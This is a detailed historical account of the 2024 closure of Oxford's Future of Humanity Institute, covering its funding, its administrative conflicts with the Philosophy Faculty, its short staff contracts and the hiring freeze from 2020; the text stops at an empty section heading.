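# The 2024 closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its causes

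## The Future of Humanity Institute and its place inside Oxford, 2005–2019

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years. According to FHI's last web page, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

FHI brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on what they called big-picture questions for human civilisation. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also trained in physics and computational neuroscience, founded and directed it. He later became widely known for a book on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In the first years the staff wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, which means using technology to extend people's abilities and lifespans. By about 2010 they had come to think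 that global catastrophes and AI mattered more, and most of their work shifted to those subjects.

That later work centred on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom had been writing about such risks since 2001, before the institute existed. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others, developed partly among FHI's staff. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's first hires, met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, in 2009, and together they started Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give 10 per cent of their earnings to causes it considers effective. Ord was then concerned with poverty in the developing world. Over the next decade much of the movement took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which led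 it to the subject FHI was already working on. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, traces longtermism to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the economist John Broome and Bostrom. The overlap between the movement's interests and FHI's had practical consequences because people in the movement came to control a great deal of money.

### A three-year project

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy ("the Faculty") when Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin, a wealthy IT entrepreneur and futurist, planned to fund research about the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70m, then the largest gift in its history. Most of it went to the new James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School.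 A small part paid for FHI, and by Ough's account it was enough to support a few people for three years.

Most of what anyone knows about FHI's money and numbers comes from Anders Sandberg, who wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after eighteen years on its staff. He warns at the start that his history will be neither unbiased nor complete. An outsider could check the grant figures, but his estimates about people are less certain.

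Sandberg's hiring shows how FHI worked from the beginning. Martin's gift would pay his salary and Bostrom would set the research agenda, but the appointment had to go through the Faculty. Faculty staff interviewed him in Oxford in July 2005, in a Faculty room named after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For its first years, FHI also shared offices in Littlegate House, an ugly office block in the city centre, with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003 and worked on similar subjects.

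### Who controls what

FHI sat near the bottom of Oxford's administrative structure. The university's Council and central offices are at the top, and the academic divisions are below them. One of these, the Humanities Division, contains nine faculties and an art school. FHI was a centre within the Philosophy faculty. It was not a separate legal body, so it handled all staffing and financial matters through the offices above it.

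The institute's staff were employees of the university, and a centre's director could pick a candidate but not employ one. The University of Oxford's *Financial Regulations*, in a version from the 2010s, allowed the head of a department to issue employment contracts only with written authorisation from the central personnel office, and required every salary to go through the university's payroll.

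FHI's director could not create a post himself. The Faculty had to request it, and the Humanities Division had to agree. According to the University of Oxford's *Governance* page for the Division, the divisional board approves requests from faculties to fill vacant posts or create new ones, as well as the academic appointments and reappointments that faculties make. Under the university's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), the chair and vice-chair of the Faculty both sit on that board by right, while the head of a centre inside a faculty has no reserved seat. The same regulations give faculties day-to-day responsibility for budgets, space and staffing, within plans that the Division monitors, so FHI's routine decisions on these matters belonged to the Faculty.

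A donor who wanted to support FHI was legally giving to the university. Under the Financial Regulations, all gifts go to a central Gift Registry, and nobody may take payment or agree to conditions for a gift above £20,000 before consulting the central Development Office. Officials review whether each proposed gift of £20,000 or more is acceptable and send doubtful cases to a committee. Under the terms of reference in Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009), its members may reopen a gift that the university has already accepted if new information about the donor emerges. Applications for research grants go through another central office, Research Services, which also negotiates the conditions. Oxford's *Donor Charter* commits the university to refusing gifts whose conditions would compromise its autonomy or academic freedom.

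Oxford held the gifts it accepted for FHI in the Faculty's accounts. The June 2020 version of the University of Oxford's *Accounting Guidance Notes* treats a gift as restricted when the donor has specified in writing that it is for a sub-unit of a department, unless it is under £10,000 or the department can spend it within the year. The department keeps a restricted gift under its own accounting code and carries any unspent balance into the next year. The Faculty therefore could not use FHI's money to hire a lecturer in ancient philosophy, for example, but FHI needed the Faculty's authorisation to spend it. The head of the unit, or someone the head had authorised, could commit up to £100,000, and the head of the division could commit up to £1m. The lead researcher on a grant answered to the head of the unit for following the rules.

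The Oxford Martin School had no part in this chain. It could fund and encourage FHI, but it could not approve a post in another part of the university. Ian Goldin, who directed the School from 2006, wanted the research it funded to have some bearing on policy, and Sandberg remembers the School as a supporter that worked across Oxford's faculties. He lists no major grant from the School after 2014, so its influence presumably faded after that.

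An institute could operate under these arrangements without much difficulty as long as it stayed small and hired rarely, as FHI did for its first decade.

### The money

The first Martin School grant, with its extensions, came to £1.3m for 2006–2012, or less than £190,000 a year, which was little to support a director and three researchers. Staff made up the shortfall with projects that academic funders would support, and this dependence kept FHI fairly close to Oxford's usual academic practices. The first big project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. Sandberg describes a double game in which staff delivered what the grant required while protecting some time for the questions they cared about. They also felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Between November 2005 and July 2007, this very small group produced 40 journal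 articles and 43 other articles and book chapters.

A second Martin School grant, for a programme on future technology, brought £1.2m for 2012–2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The insurer Amlin then gave £0.9m between 2013 and 2016. Insurers all relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk, so an error in those models would affect all of them at once. Amlin asked about this danger, and in 2015 the team developed a way to score it. As far as Sandberg knows, the project was the first collaboration with industry in the history of philosophy at Oxford. He also admits that it was never a natural fit for FHI, which later handed the research on to others.

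FHI attracted large funders after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book grew out of a chapter on AI in a book about existential risk that he had begun in 2009. Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people might be the last thing humanity ever makes, whether the outcome is good or bad. The book was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8m in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The European Research Council gave €2m for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty.

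Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then granted FHI £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, drew its approach from effective altruism, the movement that Ord had helped to start while working at FHI.

| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m |
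| 2012–2014 | Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2m |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m |
| After *Superintelligence* | European Research Council | €2m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m |

According to Sandberg, about 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. He seems to leave out the European and Future of Life grants. The amounts he counts total a little over £4m, so the 2018 grant alone was about three times what those sources had given in eleven years. Sandberg says the donation behind it was the largest the Faculty had received up to then.

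The grant also came with few restrictions on the choice of topic, and Sandberg writes that FHI was now free to expand its research wherever staff thought it would do most good. They no longer needed money from insurers or enhancement projects. But Open Philanthropy spread the grant over three years and made a large part of it conditional on successful hiring. The money was for new staff, and the Faculty had to request a post for each of them. FHI never spent a large part of the grant.

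### Forty people on short contracts

At first FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, plus changing groups of interns, summer fellows and visitors. According to Sandberg, Littlegate House was most crowded in October 2019, when there were desks in every space that could fit one.

Much of FHI's growth was in young researchers. Allan Dafoe, a professor who joined in 2017, set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might still be needed to keep the technology safe even if engineers solved the technical problems. It became FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt started the Research Scholars Programme. FHI had many applicants, but senior staff often found them too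 narrow and not very interested in how their work connected with other people's. The programme gave promising people two years at the institute to read, talk and find a direction. A scholarship scheme for doctoral students began the same year and drew people from law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. Other groups worked on biological risks and on population ethics, which asks how to value lives that do not yet exist, and their leaders were largely free to run them as they liked.

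Ough writes that FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, which was unusual for a philosophy department. Given the subjects on that list, he is very probably right, though neither he nor Sandberg gives a count.

He also writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, which is hard to support on staff numbers. In the early 2010s the Faculty had more than 50 full-time philosophers in permanent posts, and at least another 50 fixed-term, emeritus or associate members. FHI had about 40 staff at its largest. The comparison is loose because the figures are some years apart, but the Faculty would have had to lose over a fifth of its permanent philosophers by 2019 for the claim to be true. The claim might hold if one counts FHI's interns, students and visitors, or excludes Faculty members who mainly teach. It is safer to say that FHI, which began with four people,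 had by 2019 approached the size of the Faculty's permanent staff.

Turnover at FHI probably mattered more to the Faculty's office than the institute's size. Nearly everyone at FHI was on a fixed-term contract, usually of two or three years. One reason was the source of the money. Under the Financial Regulations, nobody on outside funding may have a contract that runs longer than the funding, except for a special kind of open-ended contract that needs advice from the personnel office. Sandberg says short contracts were also a deliberate choice. He writes that dismissing someone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not work out. He estimates from memory, without a tally, that "maybe about 30%" of the people FHI hired were offered an extension. Even if the true figure were 50 per cent, a great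 many people would have come and gone.

With 40 people on two- or three-year contracts, roughly 13 to 20 contracts end each year, and each leads to a renewal or a departure, and often a new search. A faculty of 50 permanent philosophers who each stay for thirty years has one or two vacancies a year. FHI may therefore have generated around ten times as much hiring work as the permanent staff of the Philosophy Faculty, whose office had to process it. The Faculty also had other temporary staff, so the real ratio was lower, but the gap must still have been wide. Disputes over rules and paperwork had begun well before 2020.

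Short contracts suited Bostrom's purposes while FHI could hire. Sandberg believes they also filtered for people who loved the work more than they wanted a career, since anyone looking for security would go elsewhere. But they left the institute vulnerable if hiring stopped. A department of tenured philosophers can go several years without a new appointment and change little. If FHI had stopped hiring in 2019 and kept extending three contracts in ten, its staff would have fallen from 40 to about 12 within three years without any dismissals. In practice, a director who could not replace people would try to keep more of them, but reappointments, like new posts, needed the approval of the Faculty and the Division.

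## Administrative friction between the institute and the Faculty before 2020

Besides contracts, FHI had to clear many other things with the Faculty. Spending a grant, travelling to a conference or hosting a visitor also meant dealing with university procedures. FHI's operations staff, who handled hiring, grants, travel, events and relations with the Faculty, did this work.

One of them, Tanya Singh, arrived in 2017 as a temporary administrator and became Bostrom's executive assistant. In *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview she gave while in the job, she distinguished operations, where staff can redesign how a thing gets done, from administration, which means working inside "a preset system that you don't control". Her examples of administration were government departments and policy bodies, but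 the description fits FHI's dealings with Oxford well. Her interview is valuable because she gave it almost six years before the closure, while most of the other recollections date from 2024 or later, when people already knew the outcome.

### Getting someone hired

Hiring seems to have caused the most trouble. Every post needed approvals, and FHI also had to satisfy an appointment panel that included Faculty members from outside the institute. Sandberg writes that in the early years the panels limited whom FHI could hire, because a new researcher had to produce work that these outsiders would understand.

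According to FHI, the process was slowest inside the Faculty. Sandberg says FHI never spent a large part of its 2018 grant because of the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires and its later hiring freezes. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the institute once lost a new recruit because the Faculty moved too slowly.

Bostrom thought the friction was partly cultural. As he caricatured it, the Faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy, waits forty years for that person to retire, and then appoints another. FHI's research agenda was meant to change as new questions came up, and he wanted to hire for it quickly. FHI's constant short-term hiring would probably have strained a Faculty office used to rare, long-term appointments, even if everyone in it wished FHI well.

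According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments when the candidate's home discipline belonged to another faculty. He doesn't explain why, though a panel of philosophers would have struggled to judge whether an engineer or an epidemiologist deserved a senior post. He also says that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and that in some cases this practically blocked it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

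Taken literally, these claims are too strong. Sandberg himself was a neuroscientist. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he recalls that his interviewers in 2005 seemed impressed that he could design websites. Eric Drexler, another early recruit, was an engineer, and Owen Cotton-Barratt was a mathematician. The obstacles were probably worst for senior posts, and they may have grown over time. Sandberg names no rejected candidate and gives no dates, so readers cannot check how often the Faculty turned people down or why.

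Oxford's salary rules also limited what FHI could pay. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks and later took an administrative job. Bostrom told Ough that the job paid next to nothing because of those rules. FHI could fill such jobs only with people who cared enough about its research to accept the pay.

### Getting money and trips cleared

Flynn was also central to the best-known complaint about money. FHI had won a small grant, which both the funder and the university had approved. The Faculty only had to pay the money into FHI's account so that staff could start using it, but this took 308 emails. One of FHI's administrators jokingly coined a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails.

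In April 2024, in an online discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn wrote that he was the person who had needed the 308 emails and that the number was not exaggerated. The emails concerned money that Oxford had already agreed to accept. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 26 hours.

The story is good evidence that the last step could go badly wrong, but weaker evidence about who was responsible, since neither Flynn nor Sandberg says what the emails were about. Some may have concerned documents that FHI had failed to supply. Staff presumably remembered this grant because it was unusually bad, so a typical grant probably involved fewer emails.

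They give no date either. Flynn was at FHI by 2017 and stayed for about three and a half years, so the episode probably came before the freeze on new hiring and fundraising that began in 2020.

There is less evidence of friction over travel and events. Bostrom wanted to host conferences and work with businesses and non-profits without having to take each arrangement through the university's offices. Neither Sandberg nor Ough gives an example of a conference or trip that the Faculty held up. The one specific complaint about travel came from the Faculty, which objected that FHI's staff were skipping the procedure.

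### What the Faculty complained about

The public knows of the Faculty's complaints secondhand, mostly from people around FHI who talked to Ough. FHI's staff were reprimanded for using Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and for travelling without completing risk assessments.

Oxford had ordinary reasons to care about staff travel and the use of private email. Employers are usually expected to consider the risks before sending people abroad, and they cannot easily retrieve work correspondence from a private account after someone leaves.

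In the November 2024 magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough also describes a SIM card that FHI bought to make a guest's stay in England easier. Nobody cancelled it afterwards, and the Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. The sums must have been tiny, but someone in the Faculty's office had to deal with a bill for a phone that its staff had never used. Ough heard the story as a representative example of FHI's carelessness.

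None of these offences would normally threaten a research institute, but their effect depended on how much goodwill FHI had with the Faculty. Ough writes that, by all accounts, FHI's director, Bostrom, spent little time maintaining relations with the Faculty.

Bostrom's working hours can't have helped relations with the Faculty. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, partly to keep in touch with his wife and young son in Montreal, with whom he spent about half of each year. His staff avoided interrupting him. Singh told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years, some of which she spent as his assistant. Bostrom guarded his time for thinking as carefully as his researchers' time, so whoever ran operations had to keep the Faculty content.

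### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the head of administration

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took that job in 2011 and worked at FHI for about four years. During that time he also helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and became its first executive director. He joined the online discussion in April 2024 because he thought people were hearing only FHI's side of the story.

Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that when he arrived, FHI's staff detested the Faculty's head of administration, whose name he thought was Tom. They saw him as a petty tyrant who blocked everything the institute wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh set out to get to know him, and the two began meeting once a month to review FHI's plans and work out how to carry them out.

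Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. These lapses had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work. Once they stopped, he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday, he helped a researcher whose wife was stuck at an airport with a visa problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh was sure that no other administrator in Oxford was working that day.

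He concluded from those years that an institute with unusual ideas should be easy to deal with in other respects, so that it can save its resistance for the things that matter. He thought FHI had done the opposite and had been badly harmed by being uncooperative on administrative matters that had little or no bearing on its intellectual freedom. FHI itself bore much of the burden, because its staff often spent far more time disputing a procedure than following it would have taken.

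He described Bostrom as stubborn and pedantic about a huge range of things, from expensive cups to fonts, and said people at FHI treated many small matters as battles to win against the Faculty or the university. These battles used up time and goodwill, which made it harder to get cooperation on anything important. He also thought this stubbornness had helped Bostrom protect the institute's intellectual independence, and he wished Bostrom had applied it more selectively.

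Ó hÉigeartaigh considers Bostrom's handling of the relationship the largest single cause of FHI's end. He says he partly rescued relations with both the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a time. This is his own account, but Flynn largely supports it. Although Flynn divides the blame differently, he credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with careful and difficult work on the relationship and says it helped keep FHI alive.

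The anecdote is strong evidence that much of the friction in the early 2010s was avoidable, but it can't show that a monthly meeting would have been enough in 2018 or 2019. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the resentment on both sides was probably too entrenched by then.

FHI had also grown much larger by then. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef where colourful fish hide in nooks, and writes that FHI "grew too big for its hole". A growing organisation has to develop its relations with its surroundings to match, and he thinks FHI closed because it did not fit the administrative culture around it. His explanation is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's. One tactful administrator could ease friction for a small group of researchers, but an institute of 40 people would have needed something more systematic, and probably a director who took part.

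### Overwork in operations

When Singh joined, FHI had an operations team of five, all of whom moved on to other roles within two to four months. For five or six months she was practically the only operations person at an institute of about 20 people, apart from a colleague who seems to have handled the website and communications. She told Wiblin and Harris that she felt whatever failed to happen at FHI in those months was her fault, although her colleagues were kind about it. She called the job the hardest she had ever had, even though she had previously worked for an Indian e-commerce company that grew to 12,000 people while she was there.

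By the summer of 2018 the team was back to almost four, and FHI planned to recruit more. But the institute was also about to expand, and each new researcher meant another contract, more travel and more forms.

A shortage of operations staff and a slow Faculty office would have made each other worse. An understaffed FHI was more likely to submit paperwork late or incomplete, which made more work for the Faculty, and the Faculty's delays then created more emails for FHI's staff. FHI couldn't quickly fix this by hiring more administrators, because hiring them went through the same slow process.

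Former staff describe administrators working extreme hours. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom recalls Singh working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, another administrator, clearing his inbox at weekends. Bostrom calls their efforts heroic. Flynn says he saw these hours himself, but he is uneasy about the praise. He writes that the sacrifices later had "terrible consequences" for people's health and family lives and sometimes for their careers, and he doesn't want others to imitate them.

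The timing of Singh's overwork is not entirely clear. Ough mentions her longest days in his account of the years after 2020, but the problem had begun by 2018, when Wiblin said he had already heard that she worked "pretty insane hours".

Former staff also disagree about the cause of the workload. Flynn blames Oxford and cites the 308 emails as an example. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the Faculty was only part of the reason. He said FHI habitually praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed the causes, and that this contributed to his decision to leave. He thought the situation could certainly have been repaired in his day. Singh said in 2018 that much of the pressure was self-imposed. She said she had always worked obsessively, even when the extra hours added nothing, and didn't think the job required it.

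All three explanations are probably partly right. Because the operations staff were willing to work so hard, FHI could keep growing for several years without settling its problems with the Faculty, and the researchers may not have noticed how bad things were. Bostrom suspects they never fully appreciated what was going on.

### Journal papers and cool ideas

The Faculty might have been more patient with FHI's paperwork if the two had agreed on what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers published in prestigious journals and cited by other academics, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

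Academic philosophers generally build their reputations on journal articles, which hiring committees rely on to compare candidates. FHI published articles too, some of them widely cited, but Bostrom wanted his staff to pursue promising questions whether the result was an article, a technical report, a briefing for officials or an argument on a whiteboard. Sandberg lists "the normal academic game", credentials and staying in one's lane among the things FHI played down. A philosopher who judged FHI by its journal articles would therefore have missed much of the work its staff were proudest of.

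The difference between FHI and the Faculty grew once FHI no longer depended on academic funders. FHI could then largely ignore academic fashion, and the Faculty had less reason to see FHI's success as its own.

The two sides also differed about urgency. Bostrom had argued in his paper *Astronomical Waste* that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. Someone who accepts this argument and believes FHI's research might help prevent human extinction will find a month's administrative delay hard to forgive. Singh told Wiblin and Harris that Oxford had many institutes to deal with and did not think FHI was saving the world. She had learned not to make that claim in her messages to the university, and not to lose heart when there was no progress.

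It is unclear how low an opinion the Faculty's philosophers had of FHI. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", but presented this only as an impression. One former FHI employee wondered whether jealousy played a part, but offered no evidence.

The Global Priorities Institute, which also belonged to the Faculty and worked on large questions about the future, outlived FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand, which gives some support to the idea that academic values mattered. But the two institutes differed in other ways, including their directors and their history with the Faculty's office, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of academic values.

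### A new chair and a list of threats

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. The chair had a say over FHI's posts both in the Faculty and on the divisional board.

This is the staff's account. Timpson declined to comment when Ough approached him, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with the general statement it had already issued about the closure.

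Bostrom declined to discuss individuals, but he told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when, he said, new rules and procedures were being introduced to "throw sand into the gears". His dates fit the staff's account of a decline after 2018. Neither he nor the staff identify a particular rule from before the freeze or say who introduced it, and his claim about the rules' purpose is an inference about other people's motives.

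The year 2018 is also hard to interpret because FHI changed so much. It took on its largest grant and two new programmes for young researchers when its operations team had only just recovered from near-collapse. Any chair who took office that year would have faced a sharp rise in requests from FHI. The deterioration that staff remember could have come from a stricter chair, a heavier workload, or both.

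By 2019 FHI's staff saw administrative friction as a threat to the institute's survival. An FHI veteran told Ough that staff held a session that year to brainstorm existential risks to FHI itself, listing suggestions in a shared online document and voting them up or down. Many people proposed some version of "administrative headwinds". Another suggestion, that too much of FHI's research was ending up in private Google documents that few people would ever read, received ten votes. The most popular suggestion received fifteen.

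In their closing statement of April 2024, staff of the Future of Humanity Institute also wrote of "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. The veteran may have borrowed the statement's wording, since he was speaking after the closure and said only that people had suggested "some version" of the phrase.

He also said that some of the 2019 suggestions mentioned "the hiring freeze", but the closing statement dates the freeze from 2020, and Ough places it late in that year. There may have been an earlier, shorter freeze, and Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes" in the plural. Staff may instead have listed a freeze as something they feared, or the veteran may have misremembered the year of the session.

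## The freeze on hiring and fundraising, 2020–2022

Around the end of 2020, FHI could no longer hire staff or raise money. Neither the Faculty nor the university has published the decision or a reason for it, and former staff say the freeze eased only occasionally before the institute closed.

### Who imposed it

Sandberg writes that the Faculty imposed the freeze, starting in 2020. Ough writes that the university imposed it late that year, which shocked FHI's staff. A former researcher who posts online as jtm remembers getting a job offer from FHI in late 2020, and says the Research Scholars Programme tried and failed to recruit a new group in January 2021. A freeze that began in the last weeks of 2020 would fit all three accounts.

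Who made the decision is less clear, though it may not matter much. The Faculty could have stopped the hiring just by not requesting posts for FHI, or officials above it could have told it to stop. jtm, who admits to having heard little beyond office conversation and a few emails, says the university disallowed the hiring but the underlying problem was FHI's poor relationship with the Faculty.

Sandberg and his senior colleagues had a grievance, but they had dealt with the Faculty for years, so their version probably deserves more weight on this point. The Faculty is less likely to have imposed the fundraising freeze alone, because Oxford's central offices process gifts and research grants.

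Every former employee Ough interviewed believed that Oxford imposed the freeze, and other measures from the same period, to throttle FHI's work, but Ough cites no document that supports this. According to jtm, a senior colleague who resigned in August 2021 attributed FHI's inability to hire or raise funds to its "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty". An anonymous critic of Bostrom wrote in 2023 that the freeze was supposed to last until FHI had resolved its administrative problems.

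If the critic is right, the Faculty may have thought it was setting a condition, while FHI's staff felt strangled. But the critic gave no source, and nobody has published a list of what FHI would have had to do.

### Oxford's pandemic freeze

Oxford cut back recruitment across the whole university in 2020, so FHI's freeze could in principle have been part of that wider cutback. Louise Richardson, then Oxford's vice-chancellor, emailed staff about a general freeze in April. According to the BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020), she planned it for an initial 12 months in response to the pandemic's financial uncertainty. In her annual speech that October, printed in the University of Oxford Gazette as *Vice-Chancellor's Oration 2020* (2020), she listed frozen recruitment among the savings that would help the university through its loss of income.

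The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) required departments, from 21 April, to suspend recruitment to posts that Oxford paid for itself unless they met strict criteria. Research posts in all but the most senior grades were exempt if external grants covered their whole cost. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported the same exemption at the time in *Staff furloughed, top officials keep high salaries*.

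Most of FHI's researchers should have come under this exemption, since outside funders paid for them. The exemption refers to grants, and FHI relied largely on donations, but the distinction probably made little difference because the same rules count posts that a donor has fully endowed as externally funded.

The rules were stricter for administrators. The protocol's opening exempted any post up to grade 10 that was fully funded by external grants, but its summary table required approval even for externally funded administrative posts. To create such a post, or to extend an administrator's fixed-term contract, a division had to apply to a central panel chaired by the university's Registrar. The division had to show that none of its other staff could absorb the work, and to meet one of several further conditions, such as full external funding.

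If officials followed the table, FHI would have found it harder to keep and replace its operations staff from the spring of 2020, some months before its own freeze. This might be why Sandberg gives only the year 2020 for the freeze, while Ough places it late in that year.

The general freeze can't explain most of what happened to FHI. When someone suggested online that FHI had just been caught up in it, jtm replied that the Global Priorities Institute, in the same Faculty and the same offices, kept hiring long after FHI had stopped. The other person argued that an outside non-profit, the Forethought Foundation, was helping the institute bypass the Faculty. As far as jtm knew, most or all of the institute's staff were ordinary university employees.

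The general rules also covered only recruitment, so they can't explain the freeze on fundraising. A university short of money would have saved little by not hiring researchers whose salaries came from donors. FHI's freeze was therefore very likely a separate decision.

The two may have become connected, however. *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, the version of the rules for Oxford's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences (MPLS) Division, records that the university handed management of the general freeze to the divisions in November 2020. From then on, departments and divisions could decide most cases without the central panels. The MPLS Division kept an exemption for posts with at least 80 per cent external funding.

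FHI's own freeze began at roughly this time, perhaps by coincidence. The timing means that the Faculty and the Humanities Division were probably deciding on FHI's posts in late 2020, which would fit Sandberg's account. Oxford had also asked departments to check that externally funded posts were not adding costs to their own budgets. If the Faculty thought FHI took up a lot of its office's time, it could have used this request as a reason to refuse new posts, though no one has said that it did.

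### What got through

The freeze applied to research scholars as well as staff. Ough says it eased occasionally after negotiation, but he gives no example and doesn't say what FHI had to offer in return. jtm started work in October 2021 and thinks hardly anyone joined after that. jtm's offer dated from late 2020, so the Faculty may only have been honouring an earlier commitment.

The grant record is also unclear. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, the foundation recommended two grants worth £1,298,023 for the programme in May 2020, before FHI's own freeze. jtm mentions another large grant for the programme in April 2021, when fundraising had supposedly stopped. This is probably the $3,121,861 that Open Philanthropy lists for research scholars in 2021.

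The Faculty may have allowed that application as an exception, or FHI may have submitted it before the freeze. Either way, jtm says the programme had still not been able to take on any new scholars. Because the programme lasted two years, missing one annual intake would leave it with about half its usual number of scholars, and missing two would leave it with none.

A smaller grant bypassed Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses and paid it through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that ran several effective altruist projects. Longterm Wiki's database entry *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates the grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy's summary of the grant doesn't explain why the money went through the charity. But an outside charity could pay for some kinds of help without asking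 the Faculty to create a post, which would have been a considerable advantage by late 2021.

### How an institute on short contracts shrinks

When staff are on short contracts, a hiring freeze steadily reduces their number. The fewer contracts the employer extends, the faster the number falls.

If an institute has 40 staff on three-year contracts with evenly spread start dates, about 13 contracts end each year. If it extends 30 per cent of them, which was Sandberg's rough estimate for FHI, four people stay and nine leave. In a normal year the institute hires nine replacements, but under a freeze it hires nobody. The table shows the result for three rates of extension. The staff numbers are hypothetical, not FHI's.

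| Share of contracts extended | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 40 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| 50 per cent | 40 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 70 per cent | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 |

Even an institute that extended most of its contracts would lose 12 people in three years. This calculation leaves out early resignations, which are likely when an institute is visibly shrinking. After a few months at FHI, jtm went part-time to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy and more concrete projects. jtm later resigned to work there full-time, citing in part FHI's lack of management, support and strategy.

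FHI's actual headcount fell at least as fast as in the illustration. Ough writes that by June 2022 it had returned to its 2017 level, when Tanya Singh arrived. Singh had described the institute at that time as having about 20 people. In the illustration, an institute that extends 30 per cent of its contracts still has about 26 people after 18 months, roughly how long the freeze had lasted by June 2022.

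The comparison is rough, because the peak of 40 came just before the pandemic and FHI may already have been smaller when the freeze began. FHI's largest team also left in 2021, and losing six people that way would be enough to account for the difference. FHI's usual short contracts, the ban on replacements and the loss of one team are enough to explain the fall in numbers without any hidden cause, such as a wave of dismissals.

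### The unspent grant

Sandberg does not say how much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3m grant FHI never spent. It is also unclear whether Oxford ever received the unspent money.

The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a donation of "up to" £13.3m. The foundation committed £6m up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. If those further funds depended on hiring, up to £7.3m was never certain to reach Oxford.

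Another database entry, Longterm Wiki's *Grant I-e-d3NKCC*, gives the maximum as £13,428,434 over three years but records an amount of only $12,250,810, a little over £9m at the July 2018 exchange rate. If that is the total the foundation eventually paid, it kept roughly £4m of the maximum, and any of the £9m that FHI didn't spend remained in Oxford. But the recorded amount may instead be an initial commitment.

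In the online discussion after the closure, one commenter estimated that FHI had at least about £10m in the bank in 2020. The commenter inferred this from Sandberg's remark about unspent money and had not seen any accounts. The estimate is probably too high. FHI received £6m of this grant at the start, so it could have held £10m of it in 2020 only if it had also received at least £4m of the recruitment money, plus enough to cover everything it had spent in the meantime.

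Despite this uncertainty, FHI had money for more people than it could hire, and a shortage of funds did not cause its decline after 2020. The freeze seems to have brought the Faculty no financial gain, though it did save the Faculty's office a great deal of work. Donations meant for FHI could not pay for the Faculty's own lecturers, and nobody in Oxford could use money that the foundation never paid out.

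### The governance team leaves

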